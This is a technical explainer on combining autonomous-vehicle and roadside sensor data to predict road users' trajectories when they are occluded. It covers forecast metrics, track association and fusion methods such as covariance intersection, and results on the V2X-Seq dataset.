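# Combining vehicle and roadside sensor data for trajectory prediction under occlusion

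## How occlusion limits an autonomous vehicle's predictions

An autonomous vehicle has to act on where other road users will be as well as where they are now. Its trajectory prediction software, also called motion forecasting software, uses what the vehicle's sensors have recorded so far to estimate the positions of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians over the next few seconds. A parked truck, a building or a queue of traffic can block the sensors' view, which is called occlusion. Occlusion may hide all or part of a road user, for a moment or for the whole approach to a junction.

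Roadside cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) can observe the same street from another position. A roadside unit, fixed equipment that sends messages to vehicles, can relay these sensors' observations over V2X, the wireless link between a vehicle and other vehicles, infrastructure or road users. Researchers call the vehicle whose driving they are studying the ego vehicle.

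### From sensor data to a plan

Most systems work in stages, each using the output of the one before. Detection finds the road users in each frame of sensor data. Tracking links detections from successive frames into a track, the sequence of one road user's past positions. The predictor turns tracks into forecasts, and the planner uses the forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision. Some newer "end-to-end" systems train these stages together as one network, but the later stages still depend on detection. If detection misses a cyclist, the planner usually can't take that cyclist into account.

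*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a track as a list of coordinates $(x^1,y^1),\dots,(x^t,y^t)$, sometimes with heading and speed. The predictor takes in this track and outputs coordinates for the steps after $t$. Many predictors also use the tracks of neighbouring road users, because drivers react to one another, and a detailed map of lanes, crossings and stop signs, which keeps the forecasts on plausible paths.

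Vehicles with the same past motion can move differently next. A car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and until it signals or starts to turn, its track doesn't show which. Predictors therefore commonly output several trajectories (usually six in benchmarks), each with a probability. The survey also points to a weakness that matters a good deal under occlusion: developers train most of these models on error-free tracks, while a vehicle in traffic has noisy and incomplete ones.

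### Scoring a forecast

Three metrics recur throughout this literature. Write $y_t$ for the true position at step $t$ and $\hat y^{(k)}_t$ for the position in the $k$-th of $K$ forecasts. With the definitions that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *TaPD*,

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{(k)}_t-y_t\rVert ,\qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat y^{(k)}_T-y_T\rVert .$$

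minADE is the average error, in metres, of the best forecast, and minFDE is the best forecast's error at its end point. The miss rate is the share of road users whose minFDE exceeds a set distance, usually 2 m.

Suppose a predictor makes three forecasts of a car's path over three steps. Forecast A is off by 0, 1 and 3 m, forecast B by 1, 2 and 2.5 m, and forecast C, a left turn the car never makes, by 2, 7 and 15 m. The average errors are 1.33, 1.83 and 8 m, so minADE is 1.33 m, from A. The smallest end-point error, minFDE, is 2.5 m, from B. This exceeds the 2 m threshold, so the car counts as a miss. If minFDE for three other road users is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 m, the miss rate over all four is 25% and the mean minFDE is about 1.3 m.

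Forecast C does not worsen the predictor's score here, whatever its probability, although a planner might have braked for it. Under occlusion, a more serious gap is that a road user without a track gets no forecast and, on most benchmarks, is not scored. The metrics can therefore look excellent even when they leave out a hidden pedestrian the vehicle might hit.

These scores come from open-loop tests, which run on recorded data, so the system's output doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and the scene responds, so researchers can count collisions. Open-loop tests use real traffic, but only closed-loop tests can show whether a better forecast would have prevented a collision, and simulated traffic is only as realistic as its programming. In both kinds of test, researchers measure the benefit of roadside data against a vehicle-only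 baseline, which is the same or a comparable system without that data.

### Never seen, partly seen, or reacting to someone unseen

Occlusion harms predictions in different ways depending on who is hidden. In the simplest case, a pedestrian is behind a truck and the ego vehicle has never detected them. The vehicle has no track for the pedestrian, so a predictor that works only from tracks cannot predict their path, however accurate it is for visible road users.

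A predictor can still forecast the path of a road user seen only briefly or with gaps, but only from a short or broken track. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of short tracks using Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 recorded traffic scenarios from six cities. A predictor trained on 5 s histories had a minFDE of 1.28 m, which rose to 1.53 m when it received only the last second of each history. The same design trained on 1 s histories had a minFDE of 1.32 m. Most of the increase therefore came from the mismatch between the history lengths used in training and testing, and little came from the missing four seconds themselves.

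Predictions on a real street would be worse than that result suggests, because the researchers shortened accurate tracks without leaving gaps, and every shortened track still ended at the road user's present position. In *Toward Occlusion Capable Human Trajectory Prediction*, a 2024 master's thesis from Delft, Féry stresses that occlusions break tracks into fragments and often hide the most recent positions. A forecast must then start from where the person was last visible and cover the hidden interval before it reaches the future. Noise makes prediction harder still, since a few imprecise positions give a poor estimate of speed and heading.

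In the remaining case, which is easier to overlook, a car is in full view and has a long, clean track, but its forecast is bad because the road user it is about to react to is out of sight. For example, an oncoming car may be about to brake for a cyclist whom the ego vehicle's sensors cannot detect. The predictor has data on the car and the lane but not the cyclist, so it will probably forecast that the car drives on.

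*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes, a widely used set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, are fully unobservable at any given time step, meaning that no lidar or radar return falls on them. This figure overstates occlusion in one respect, because it includes people and vehicles beyond sensor range as well as those hidden behind something. It also misses some occlusion, because a pedestrian whom the recording car never sensed at any point is not in the data.

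### What one second of warning is worth

A worked example shows why the never-seen case matters most for safety. A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A pedestrian walks out from behind a truck and becomes visible 1 s before the two would meet, when the car is 10 m away. Allow 0.4 s for the system to react and braking at 6 m/s². The distance the car needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.4 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 12.3 \text{ m}.$$

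Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s detects an occluded pedestrian only when they are 10 m ahead. The car covers 4 m during its 0.4 s reaction time, then brakes at 6 m/s² over the remaining 6 m and reaches the pedestrian at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 6} \approx 5.3$ m/s. If a roadside sensor instead reports the pedestrian when the car is 30 m, or 3 s, away, the same braking stops the car with about 17.7 m to spare. Gentler braking of about 1.9 m/s² would also stop it in time.

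In this example, the car needs about 1.23 s of warning, less than a quarter of a second more than its own sensors give. Roadside sensors have to supply the difference, and each 0.1 s of latency (the age of a roadside observation when the vehicle uses it) reduces the margin by 1 m. Even if roadside sensors detect the pedestrian three seconds ahead, the pedestrian may still be walking along behind the truck. The car then brakes early only if the predictor gives enough weight to the possibility that the pedestrian will step out.

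A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 had much the same geometry. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) past a queue of five vehicles near a school. A 9-year-old got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but struck the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at contact as below 6 mph and claims, based on the company's own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

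If those figures hold up, the car reacted very well to what its sensors could detect. But the comparison is only about reaction in "this same situation", and does not show whether a careful driver would have passed the queue more slowly. When NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation, it noted that this was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB drew partly on footage from a school surveillance camera, so a fixed camera did have a view of the queue. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include the timings needed to judge whether that view could have provided a useful warning.

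### What a vehicle can do alone

A car can compensate for a poor view by slowing down. With the reaction time and braking above, a car that gets 1 s of warning can stop in time from 7.2 m/s or less. With 0.5 s of warning, the limit falls to 1.2 m/s, a slow walking pace. Slowing down works, but a car would have to do it often on city streets, where many parked vehicles can block its view.

Software can also account for road users that might be hidden. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) describes early methods that assumed the worst case, such as an endlessly long vehicle coming out of the hidden area at top speed. Planning for that case is safe in theory, but it can lead to deadlock in dense traffic, and a car that brakes for no visible reason can create new dangers.

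Later methods learn to estimate how likely each patch of hidden road is to contain a road user. They too can predict many road users that don't exist. SceneInformer gives occupied points a weight of 50 in training, so it is penalized less for marking several points around a likely spot than for missing the occupied one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' replacement for SceneInformer pairs each real road user with exactly one prediction during training, which reduces the duplicates.

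The behaviour of visible traffic also offers clues about hidden road users. When a car brakes sharply before a crossing, a predictor can infer that there may be a pedestrian, even one that is out of view. But the driver may equally have braked for congestion or a parking space.

Memory helps a vehicle predict the movement of hidden road users that were visible a moment ago. Papais and colleagues developed a system that keeps a hidden road user in the scene and moves it along its expected path. SparseDrive, the system they built on, tends to drop it. On a detection score from 0 to 1, SparseDrive got 0 for unobservable road users, while the new system got 0.249 for them and 0.421 for visible ones. In open-loop tests, the new system's planned path was also closer to the human driver's, with the average error falling from 0.61 to 0.54 m.

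On 600 samples with a hidden road user near the planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163% to 0.08%, or from roughly one collision to less than one. The "true" positions of hidden road users are also partly reconstructions that assume smooth motion, so the test favours a system that assumes the same. According to the study, remembered positions become outdated during long occlusions, and the benchmark does not cover sudden stops or turns by hidden road users.

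Other work accepts that tracks will be bad and tries to limit the effect on predictions. Da Silva Martins (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, gives the predictor the uncertainty of each tracked position as an input, so that less certain positions can have less influence on the forecast. *HiMAP* (2026) presents a predictor that keeps forecasting when tracking fails. These are sensible approaches for road users who are partly seen. But if a child is standing between two parked cars and the vehicle's sensors have never detected them, a vehicle on its own can only estimate the probability that someone is there.

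### What the roadside adds, and what it sends

A roadside sensor can observe some of the road users whose presence and movements the ego vehicle would otherwise have to guess. It can be mounted higher than a car's roof, and it views the road from a different angle. Because it stays in one place, it may already have been tracking a pedestrian for some time before the ego vehicle arrives. In the standard example, given in *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (Chen, Bhadani and Head, 2024), a vehicle needs to turn left and a large truck hides the oncoming traffic, but roadside cameras can see the whole intersection.

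Chen and colleagues treat the roadside tracks as "free from occlusions" in their problem setup, and test on V2X-Seq, a real-world dataset of vehicle and roadside tracks. That assumption does not hold in general, because roadside sensors can be occluded too. For example, a camera might be 6 m up a pole, with the far side of a 3.5 m high truck 20 m from the pole. The line of sight over the truck drops 1 m in every 8, so a person 1.7 m tall is completely hidden for the first 14 m behind it. If the far side of the truck is 5 m from the pole, the hidden strip shrinks to under 4 m. Mounting the camera higher also shortens the strip but does not eliminate it. Roadside data helps because the vehicle and the roadside sensor have blind spots in different places.

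What the roadside sends can sit at any of four levels of sharing:

- raw sensor data, such as images or lidar points, which the vehicle processes together with its own
- network features, the numerical summaries that a neural network computes from the sensor data partway through detection
- tracks, the past positions of each road user the roadside has followed
- forecasts, the roadside's own predictions of where those road users will go

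The choice of what to share largely determines the size of the message. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu et al., 2026), which studies sharing between vehicles, limits each forecast message to 1,500 bytes, sent ten times a second, to fit a current radio standard. Among the feature-sharing systems it lists, one needs about 120 kilobytes per message and an unusually compact one needs about 4. But a vehicle that receives only a forecast cannot check the image to see whether the roadside system misclassified a signpost as a pedestrian.

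Papers often label these options "early", "intermediate" and "late" fusion, but they use the labels inconsistently. Abdel Madjid and colleagues, for example, use "intermediate" both for merging feature maps and for a model that merges past trajectories, although the two methods send different data and fail in different ways.

At every level, the vehicle has to align the roadside data with its own. A pose error, which is an error in a sensor's assumed position or heading, shifts all of that sensor's data. When the vehicle receives tracks or forecasts, it must also decide which roadside observations and which of its own belong to the same road user, a step called association. A wrong match can assign one pedestrian's history to another, and a missed match can make the vehicle count the same pedestrian twice.

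## Turning two sensor views into one track

When the ego vehicle and a roadside unit each keep a list of detected road users, with their positions and speeds, the software must combine the two lists into one for the predictor. It converts both lists to the same coordinate system and time, works out which entries are the same road user, merges those entries, and keeps any that only the roadside sensors have detected. These steps are simple on clean data, and most of the difficulty comes from errors that the formulas don't account for.

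### One coordinate system and one clock

A roadside sensor measures positions relative to itself. Let $t_r$ and $\theta_r$ be its position and heading on the map, and $t_v$ and $\theta_v$ those of the ego vehicle. A road user at $p_r$ in the roadside sensor's coordinates is then at

$$p_{\text{map}} = R(\theta_r)\,p_r + t_r,\qquad p_{\text{ego}} = R(\theta_v)^{\top}\,(p_{\text{map}} - t_v),$$

where $R(\theta)$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta$. For example, a roadside sensor at (40, 20) on the map, in metres, faces west and detects a pedestrian 15 m ahead of it and 3 m to its left. That puts the pedestrian at (25, 17) on the map. For a car at (0, 15) heading east, the pedestrian is 25 m ahead and 2 m to the left.

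Errors in either sensor's pose carry over into the result. Engineers can spend time calibrating a fixed sensor. *CoInfra* (2025), which used a network of 14 roadside sensor nodes on a university campus in Waterloo, first estimated each node's pose roughly, using markers whose positions a precisely located shuttle had measured. It then refined the estimate by fitting the node's lidar points to a detailed map, and it repeats the calibration when a sensor may have drifted. The ego vehicle's pose changes constantly, so it has to come from live localization.

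The two lists also describe different moments, because processing and sending a roadside observation takes time. The usual correction moves each road user along at its last known velocity $v$:

$$p(t_{\text{now}}) \approx p(t_{\text{obs}}) + v\,(t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{obs}}).$$

Before this correction, an object travelling at 12 m/s is 2.4 m out of place if its position arrives 200 ms late. With an accurate timestamp, the correction removes most of that error. Even if the object brakes at 6 m/s² throughout the delay, the corrected position is only about 0.12 m off. But if the roadside clock is 200 ms fast, the software calculates a delay of zero and the full 2.4 m error remains.

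This problem can go unnoticed in work on recorded data. *V2X-Seq* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined the two views for its dataset by interpolating the roadside positions to the timestamp of each vehicle frame. Interpolation needs an observation before and after that moment, and a car on the road doesn't yet have the later one.

A timing error is also easy to mistake for a pose error. *Sparse2comm* (2026), a system for sharing network features, notes that both appear as a shift in position, and it corrects time before space. Comparing moving and parked cars helps to distinguish the two errors. A wrong clock shifts only moving cars, along their direction of travel, whereas a pose error shifts parked cars too.

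Pippuri, Jayawickrama and Ojala (2026), in *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing*, estimated both errors together at a junction in Helsinki. They searched for the shift, rotation and clock offset that brought detections from a lamp-post radar and a car's lidar closest together over five calibration runs. The search is a little circular, because detections must be matched before the distance between them can be measured, when the calibration is still wrong. They therefore accepted pairs up to 4 m apart. They also penalized solutions with too few matches, since a bad calibration could otherwise score well on a few pairs that happened to be close.

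### Which observations belong together

With both lists aligned, the software computes a cost $c_{ij}$ for pairing the vehicle's object $i$ with the roadside's object $j$, usually the distance between them. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total cost,

$$\min_{a}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad a_{ij}\in\{0,1\},$$

where $a_{ij}=1$ means that $i$ and $j$ are a pair, and every object on the shorter list gets exactly one partner.

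Minimizing the total matters when road users are close together. Suppose pedestrians A and B stand 2 m apart, and a pose error shifts both roadside positions 1.2 m along the line from A to B. Roadside object 1 is really A, and object 2 is really B. The distances in metres are:

| | Roadside 1 | Roadside 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Vehicle B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A greedy method, which takes the closest pair first, matches B with 1. That leaves A and 2, which are 3.2 m apart. The Hungarian algorithm compares the total distances of the two possible pairings, 2.4 m and 4.0 m, and correctly chooses the smaller. It becomes unreliable once the shift reaches 2 m, the distance between the pedestrians, because both pairings then have the same total distance.

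Box overlap is an alternative to distance. The overlap score is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It suits large objects better than small ones. Shifting a 4.5 m car by 1.05 m along its length gives a score of 0.62, but the same shift leaves no overlap for a pedestrian 0.6 m wide.

The Hungarian algorithm will pair objects that are nowhere near each other if nothing closer is available, so the software needs a gate, a limit beyond which it rejects a pair. A gate can be a fixed distance, or it can scale with the uncertainty of the positions:

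$$d^2 = (x_i-x_j)^{\top}(P_i+P_j)^{-1}(x_i-x_j)\le\gamma .$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_j$ are covariance matrices, which describe how uncertain each position is in every direction, and $d$ is the separation in units of the expected error. The gate must be loose enough to avoid splitting one road user into two, but tight enough to avoid merging neighbours. In the greedy example above, a 3 m gate would reject the match between A and 2, leaving three pedestrians on the list when there are only two.

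Comparing whole histories gives more evidence than comparing single positions, since two cars that are close now may have come from different streets. Yu and colleagues matched boxes by distance with the Hungarian algorithm, then compared the two trajectories behind each match and removed matches with low similarity. Annotators then corrected the matches by hand in the tracking part of the dataset, but not in the much larger forecasting part, so some wrong matches probably remain in the data that researchers use as ground truth. *CoPAD* (Wu, Qiao and Zhang, 2025), a trajectory predictor, applies the Hungarian algorithm only to the first and last moments of the histories, because matching at every step would take too much time and memory. This presumably works less well for a road user missing from one view at either moment, which is common under occlusion.

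Software can also store its matches for later use. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) records, for each local track, which other stations have reported the same road user and the track number each one uses. Some predictors, such as V2X-Graph, instead learn the association inside the neural network.

With one vehicle and one roadside unit, a computer can quickly find the best pairing of their tracks. *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (Wolf, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the best grouping is NP-hard for three or more sensors, so no known method for finding it stays fast as the problem grows. A system at a junction with several roadside units therefore has to rely on approximations, unless the units first combine their own observations into one list.

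### Merging the pairs and keeping the rest

For a matched pair, the standard approach weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. In one dimension, with estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$,

$$\hat x=\frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2+x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2},\qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

Suppose the vehicle has a poor, partly blocked view of a car and estimates its position with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, while the roadside sensor's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The roadside estimate gets 90% of the weight, and the merged position has a stated standard deviation of 0.47 m.

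A Kalman filter, the usual tool for tracking, applies the same rule repeatedly. It predicts where the object should be by now, then moves the prediction towards the new measurement $z$:

$$x = x^- + K(z-x^-),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_-^2}{\sigma_-^2+\sigma_z^2}.$$

If the predicted position is accurate to 1.5 m and the roadside measurement to 0.5 m, $K$ is again 0.9. When neither sensor detects the object, the filter uses the prediction alone and its uncertainty grows.

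The roadside objects left without a partner go onto the list as new road users. Wu and colleagues write the whole operation as

$$\mathcal T_{\text{fused}}=\mathcal K(\mathcal T_{\text{matched}})\cup\mathcal T_{\text{unmatched}},$$

where $\mathcal K$ is the Kalman filter. The unmatched set matters most under occlusion. A pedestrian hidden behind a truck has no counterpart on the vehicle's list, so the vehicle has to accept the entry without a second view to confirm it. A failed match produces exactly the same kind of entry.

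Choosing how long to wait before trusting a new track is therefore difficult. In Helsinki, the team confirmed a track after a single detection to keep the comparison between methods fair. A track then survived about 5 s without further detections. A deployed system might require several detections, but each extra frame at 10 Hz reduces the warning time by 0.1 s.

*Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) simulated "ghosts", or detected objects that do not exist, on a highway where cars shared their detections. Ghosts appeared even with accurate data, mostly at short range. The system allowed only one track from each sender in a group of matched tracks, so a second nearby track from the same sender could be left over and become a ghost.

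A companion simulation by Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, measures both the benefit and the harm of fusion. When half of the cars shared data and there were no errors, the ego vehicle located about 98% of surrounding vehicles to within 5 m, compared with 71% of even the nearest ones using only its own sensors. When the senders' satellite positions had a standard deviation of 2 m, its list of vehicles contained about one surplus vehicle for every 50 m of distance from the ego vehicle. With much noisier sensors, it contained about four. That noise is severe, with a standard deviation of 5 m for an object 100 m away. I expect fewer surplus vehicles with roadside data, because a surveyed roadside unit should not have the satellite error of a moving sender, but the simulations did not include roadside data.

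### What a longer history is worth

Once the views share a track, the predictor may have 5 s of positions for a car that the vehicle itself has observed for half a second. A straight-line fit shows how much that can help. Suppose the car moves at constant velocity and each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $n$ positions at intervals of $\Delta t$, the standard deviation of the fitted speed is

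$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sigma}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}} .$$

With $\sigma=0.3$ m and ten frames a second, 5 frames give a speed error of about 0.95 m/s, which leads to a position error of 4.7 m after 5 s. With 50 frames, the speed error is about 0.03 m/s and the position error after 5 s is 0.15 m. Ten times as many frames reduce the error by a factor of about 32 because the extra positions average out noise and span a longer distance.

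These figures overstate the benefit of long histories, because errors in successive frames tend to be similar, for instance when a detector keeps placing a half-hidden car too far forward. If each error lasted half a second, 50 frames would contain only about ten independent readings, and the speed error would be closer to 0.07 m/s.

The constant-velocity assumption fails when a car turns or brakes. If a car began braking at 3 m/s² one second ago, the 50-frame fit still relies mostly on positions from before the braking and overestimates the current speed by about 2.9 m/s. The 5-frame fit overestimates it by only 0.6 m/s, in addition to its larger random error. Real predictors can learn to give recent positions more weight, so their errors can be smaller.

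The result also has to fit with the test by Fan and colleagues, in which a predictor trained on 1 s histories did almost as well as one trained on 5 s. Their tracks were accurate, so one second already gave a good estimate of speed and a longer history had little noise to remove. The extra frames should help more on the noisy tracks of a partly hidden road user.

### How a precise sensor can mislead

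In the earlier example, the vehicle places the car to within 1.5 m and the roadside sensor places it to within 0.5 m. If the roadside sensor's assumed heading is 1° off and the car is 60 m away from it, the roadside position shifts sideways by $60\sin 1^\circ\approx1.05$ m. Since the roadside estimate has 90% of the weight, the merged position moves by about 0.94 m, twice its stated uncertainty of 0.47 m, and may be less accurate than the vehicle's own estimate.

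The gate gives no protection here. The expected disagreement between the two estimates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2+0.5^2}\approx1.6$ m, so a gap of 1.05 m looks ordinary. Even the 2.4 m error from an uncorrected 200 ms delay is only about 1.5 standard deviations and would probably pass too.

More data doesn't help either, because the heading error is the same in every frame. If a Kalman filter models this error as independent noise in each frame, its estimated uncertainty will keep shrinking while the position stays wrong.

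A constant offset barely changes the estimated speed if the whole track comes from one sensor, but it can distort the speed if the track combines both views. If the first 25 of 50 positions come from the misaligned roadside sensor and the last 25 from the vehicle, the track contains a sideways jump of 1.05 m. A straight-line fit turns that jump into a sideways speed of about 0.3 m/s, ten times the random error for 50 frames, and puts the car's predicted position 1.6 m to one side after 5 s. The predictor could wrongly treat this as the start of a lane change.

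One remedy is to include the pose error in the stated uncertainty. If the roadside system allows for a heading error of about 1°, its sideways standard deviation at 60 m rises from 0.5 to 1.16 m. The roadside estimate's weight drops to 63%, and the merged position is off by 0.66 m with a stated uncertainty of 0.92 m. A planner can use this estimate safely because the stated uncertainty, though larger, now covers the error.

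Measuring the error and removing it is better still. *CoMET* (2026) uses the road users that both views detect as reference points. It compares their vehicle and roadside positions to find the shift shared by the whole roadside message, then applies the same correction to the hidden road users that only the roadside detected. Merging roadside detections raised a detection score by 1.0 point with the poses available live, but would have raised it by 7.4 points with corrected offsets. The method needs some road users that both views detect, and an ego vehicle facing the side of a truck may have few.

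Arithmetic of this kind can show how an error passes through the procedure and how large it must be to matter. At 60 m, for example, the heading has to be right to within about half a degree to keep the merged error below the stated 0.47 m. Only measurements can show how often a roadside sensor is a degree out, whether a trained predictor would ignore the false sideways speed, or whether anyone would get hurt.

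Over the ten Helsinki evaluation runs, the lidar-equipped car located a target car with a root-mean-square error of 0.84 m. The roadside radar's error was 3.27 m, and its track was within 5 m of the target only 21.5% of the time. Merging both with inverse-variance weights gave an error of 0.81 m. Tuning had set the radar's standard deviation to 9 m and the lidar's to 0.5 m, so the radar had only about 0.3% of the weight whenever the software averaged the two.

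Pippuri and colleagues then deleted the lidar's detections of the target for up to 10 s to imitate an occlusion. The lidar-only tracker, which just extrapolated, had the lowest error at every duration, even though radar data should have helped most here. Over a 10 s occlusion, its typical error was 2.81 m, compared with 2.92 and 2.95 m for the two merging methods. Under the textbook assumptions, an extra reading cannot increase the expected error. The radar's errors evidently did not meet those assumptions, though the separate tuning of each method may also have contributed. The test used a single traffic radar with poor coverage of the target, so the result is little evidence of how a good roadside lidar would perform.

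### When the two sources share errors

Inverse-variance merging also assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. Tracks from separate filters often do not, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that merging them as if they did gives overconfident results. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) lists three causes of dependent errors. Both filters may use the same motion model, so when a car brakes unexpectedly, both estimates run ahead of it. The sensors may also interfere with each other, or both estimates may contain some of the same data.

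Shared data is a particular risk when messages travel in both directions. Suppose the vehicle sends its track to the roadside unit, which sends it back unchanged. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, merging it with ten returned copies as if they were independent lowers the stated uncertainty to 0.15 m, although no new measurements have been added. In a simulated junction, Forsling and colleagues had two vehicles track a turning van and exchange their estimates. Inverse-variance merging made the estimate so overconfident that new measurements received too little weight and the track overshot the turn.

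Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997, avoids this without needing to know how the errors are related. It shares out a total weight of one between the two estimates:

$$P^{-1}=\omega P_1^{-1}+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1},\qquad \hat x=P\left(\omega P_1^{-1}x_1+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1}x_2\right),\qquad 0\le\omega\le1 .$$

The software chooses $\omega$ to minimize the merged uncertainty $P$, measured, for example, by the sum of the variances. Inverse-variance merging would give both terms a weight of one and so count any shared information twice. Covariance intersection never understates the merged uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as the inputs' uncertainties are not understated.

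Covariance intersection works best when the two sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose the vehicle's camera places a car to within 2 m along its line of sight and 0.3 m across it, and a roadside camera views the same car at a right angle to the first. Covariance intersection gives an uncertainty of 0.42 m in both directions. If the errors were independent, inverse-variance merging would correctly give 0.30 m, so the more cautious estimate would be about 40% larger.

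When one estimate is better in every direction, covariance intersection keeps it and discards the other. With our 1.5 m and 0.5 m estimates, it keeps the roadside estimate and discards the vehicle's. A 1° heading error then shifts the result by the full 1.05 m, slightly more than before, although the stated uncertainty is only 0.5 m. Covariance intersection protects against correlated errors, but not against sensor misalignment that the stated uncertainty leaves out.

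Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a smaller uncertainty than covariance intersection when combining two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. They found a counterexample for three or more estimates, so a vehicle that merges several roadside tracks this way may be more cautious than necessary. Partial knowledge of the correlation also helps. Split covariance intersection separates each error into an independent part and a part that may be correlated, and applies the caution only to the second part. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes the general approach as replacing an uncertainty that cannot be computed with a computable but pessimistic one.

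Some designs avoid merging tracks from separate filters. *Environment Modeling Based on Generic Infrastructure Sensor Interfaces* (2019) describes roadside sensors that send individual detections to a central computer for tracking. The sensors don't filter their data beforehand, so the system avoids the problem of unknown correlation between tracks. The drawback is that all tracking depends on the central computer.

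*Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues, 2021) keeps the vehicle's object list separate from the roadside list. The planner checks its path against both, so an error in one list cannot corrupt the other, and the vehicle's own data cannot return to it and be mistaken for independent confirmation. However, a car that appears on both lists in slightly different places may make the planner more cautious than it needs to be. Separate lists also don't repair a broken track history, so a predictor that needs one long track still depends on association and merging.

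## Merging tracks before prediction: results on the V2X-Seq dataset

The simplest way to use a merged track is to feed it to a predictor designed for a single vehicle's data. Most tests of this approach on real traffic use V2X-Seq. Roadside data generally helps in these tests, but the benefit is small and varies between studies. The original results also suggest that some of the benefit comes from extra training rather than from a live roadside view.

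### What the dataset contains

Yu and colleagues recorded traffic at 28 intersections in the Yizhuang area of Beijing, with 336 hours from the roadside and 336 hours from a self-driving car. According to the *Appendix for V2X-Seq Dataset and Benchmarks*, each intersection had four to six pairs of cameras and 300-beam lidars, enough to cover the whole junction. The car carried a 40-beam lidar and six cameras. Trained detection and tracking software turned the recordings into tracks. The appendix lists only camera images as input for the roadside tracks, so they may be less accurate than they would have been with lidar data.

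V2X-Seq divides its tracks into 10 s scenes at ten frames a second. A predictor receives the first 5 s and forecasts the next 5 s. About 50,000 scenes include both the vehicle and roadside views, and each view also has about 80,000 scenes of its own. All scenes include a lane map, and those with a roadside view also include the colour of each traffic light and the time until it changes.

Software also matched and merged the reference tracks, without the manual corrections that the tracking part of the dataset received. The "true" future of a car is therefore the output of a detector and tracker, including any errors.

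Each scene has one to five target road users, all near the ego vehicle, and the benchmark scores only the forecasts for these targets. The team favoured tracks with turns, lane changes, braking or acceleration, which makes the test harder than average traffic. It also favoured complete tracks, so road users missing from both views for several seconds were less likely to become targets, which makes the test easier.

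Yu and colleagues also set latency to zero in the forecasting task. They acknowledge that roadside data would arrive late in practice, but leave out the delay to study merging on its own.

### Live merging and pretraining

The V2X-Seq baseline method, PP-VIC, has two steps. First, a tracker called CBMOT merges the vehicle and roadside observations of each road user, frame by frame through the history. It uses a roadside track only if the track is fairly complete or has very high detection scores. This should keep out many ghost tracks, but it could also exclude a pedestrian whom the roadside camera detects poorly. An ordinary predictor then forecasts trajectories from the merged tracks and the map.

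Yu and colleagues tested two predictors, HiVT and TNT. HiVT uses attention, a learned weighting of the inputs, to relate each road user to its neighbours, its own past and the nearby lanes. TNT first selects likely end points and then works out a path to each one. In another experiment, the team pretrained each predictor on the 80,000 roadside scenes, trained it further on the vehicle's data, and tested it without roadside data.

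| Predictor | Use of roadside data | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | None | 1.55 | 2.59 | 0.36 |
| HiVT | Live, through PP-VIC | 1.27 | 2.36 | 0.35 |
| HiVT | Pretraining only | 1.52 | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| TNT | None | 12.01 | 24.15 | 0.84 |
| TNT | Live, through PP-VIC | 8.27 | 17.25 | 0.76 |
| TNT | Pretraining only | 4.36 | 9.23 | 0.62 |

TNT's improvements are large, but its best predicted end point is 17 m off, which is of little use to a planner. HiVT's results are more informative. Live roadside data reduced its minFDE by 9%, but only one target in a hundred stopped being a miss, so most of the improvement must have come from targets whose end-point error was already within 2 m or stayed above it.

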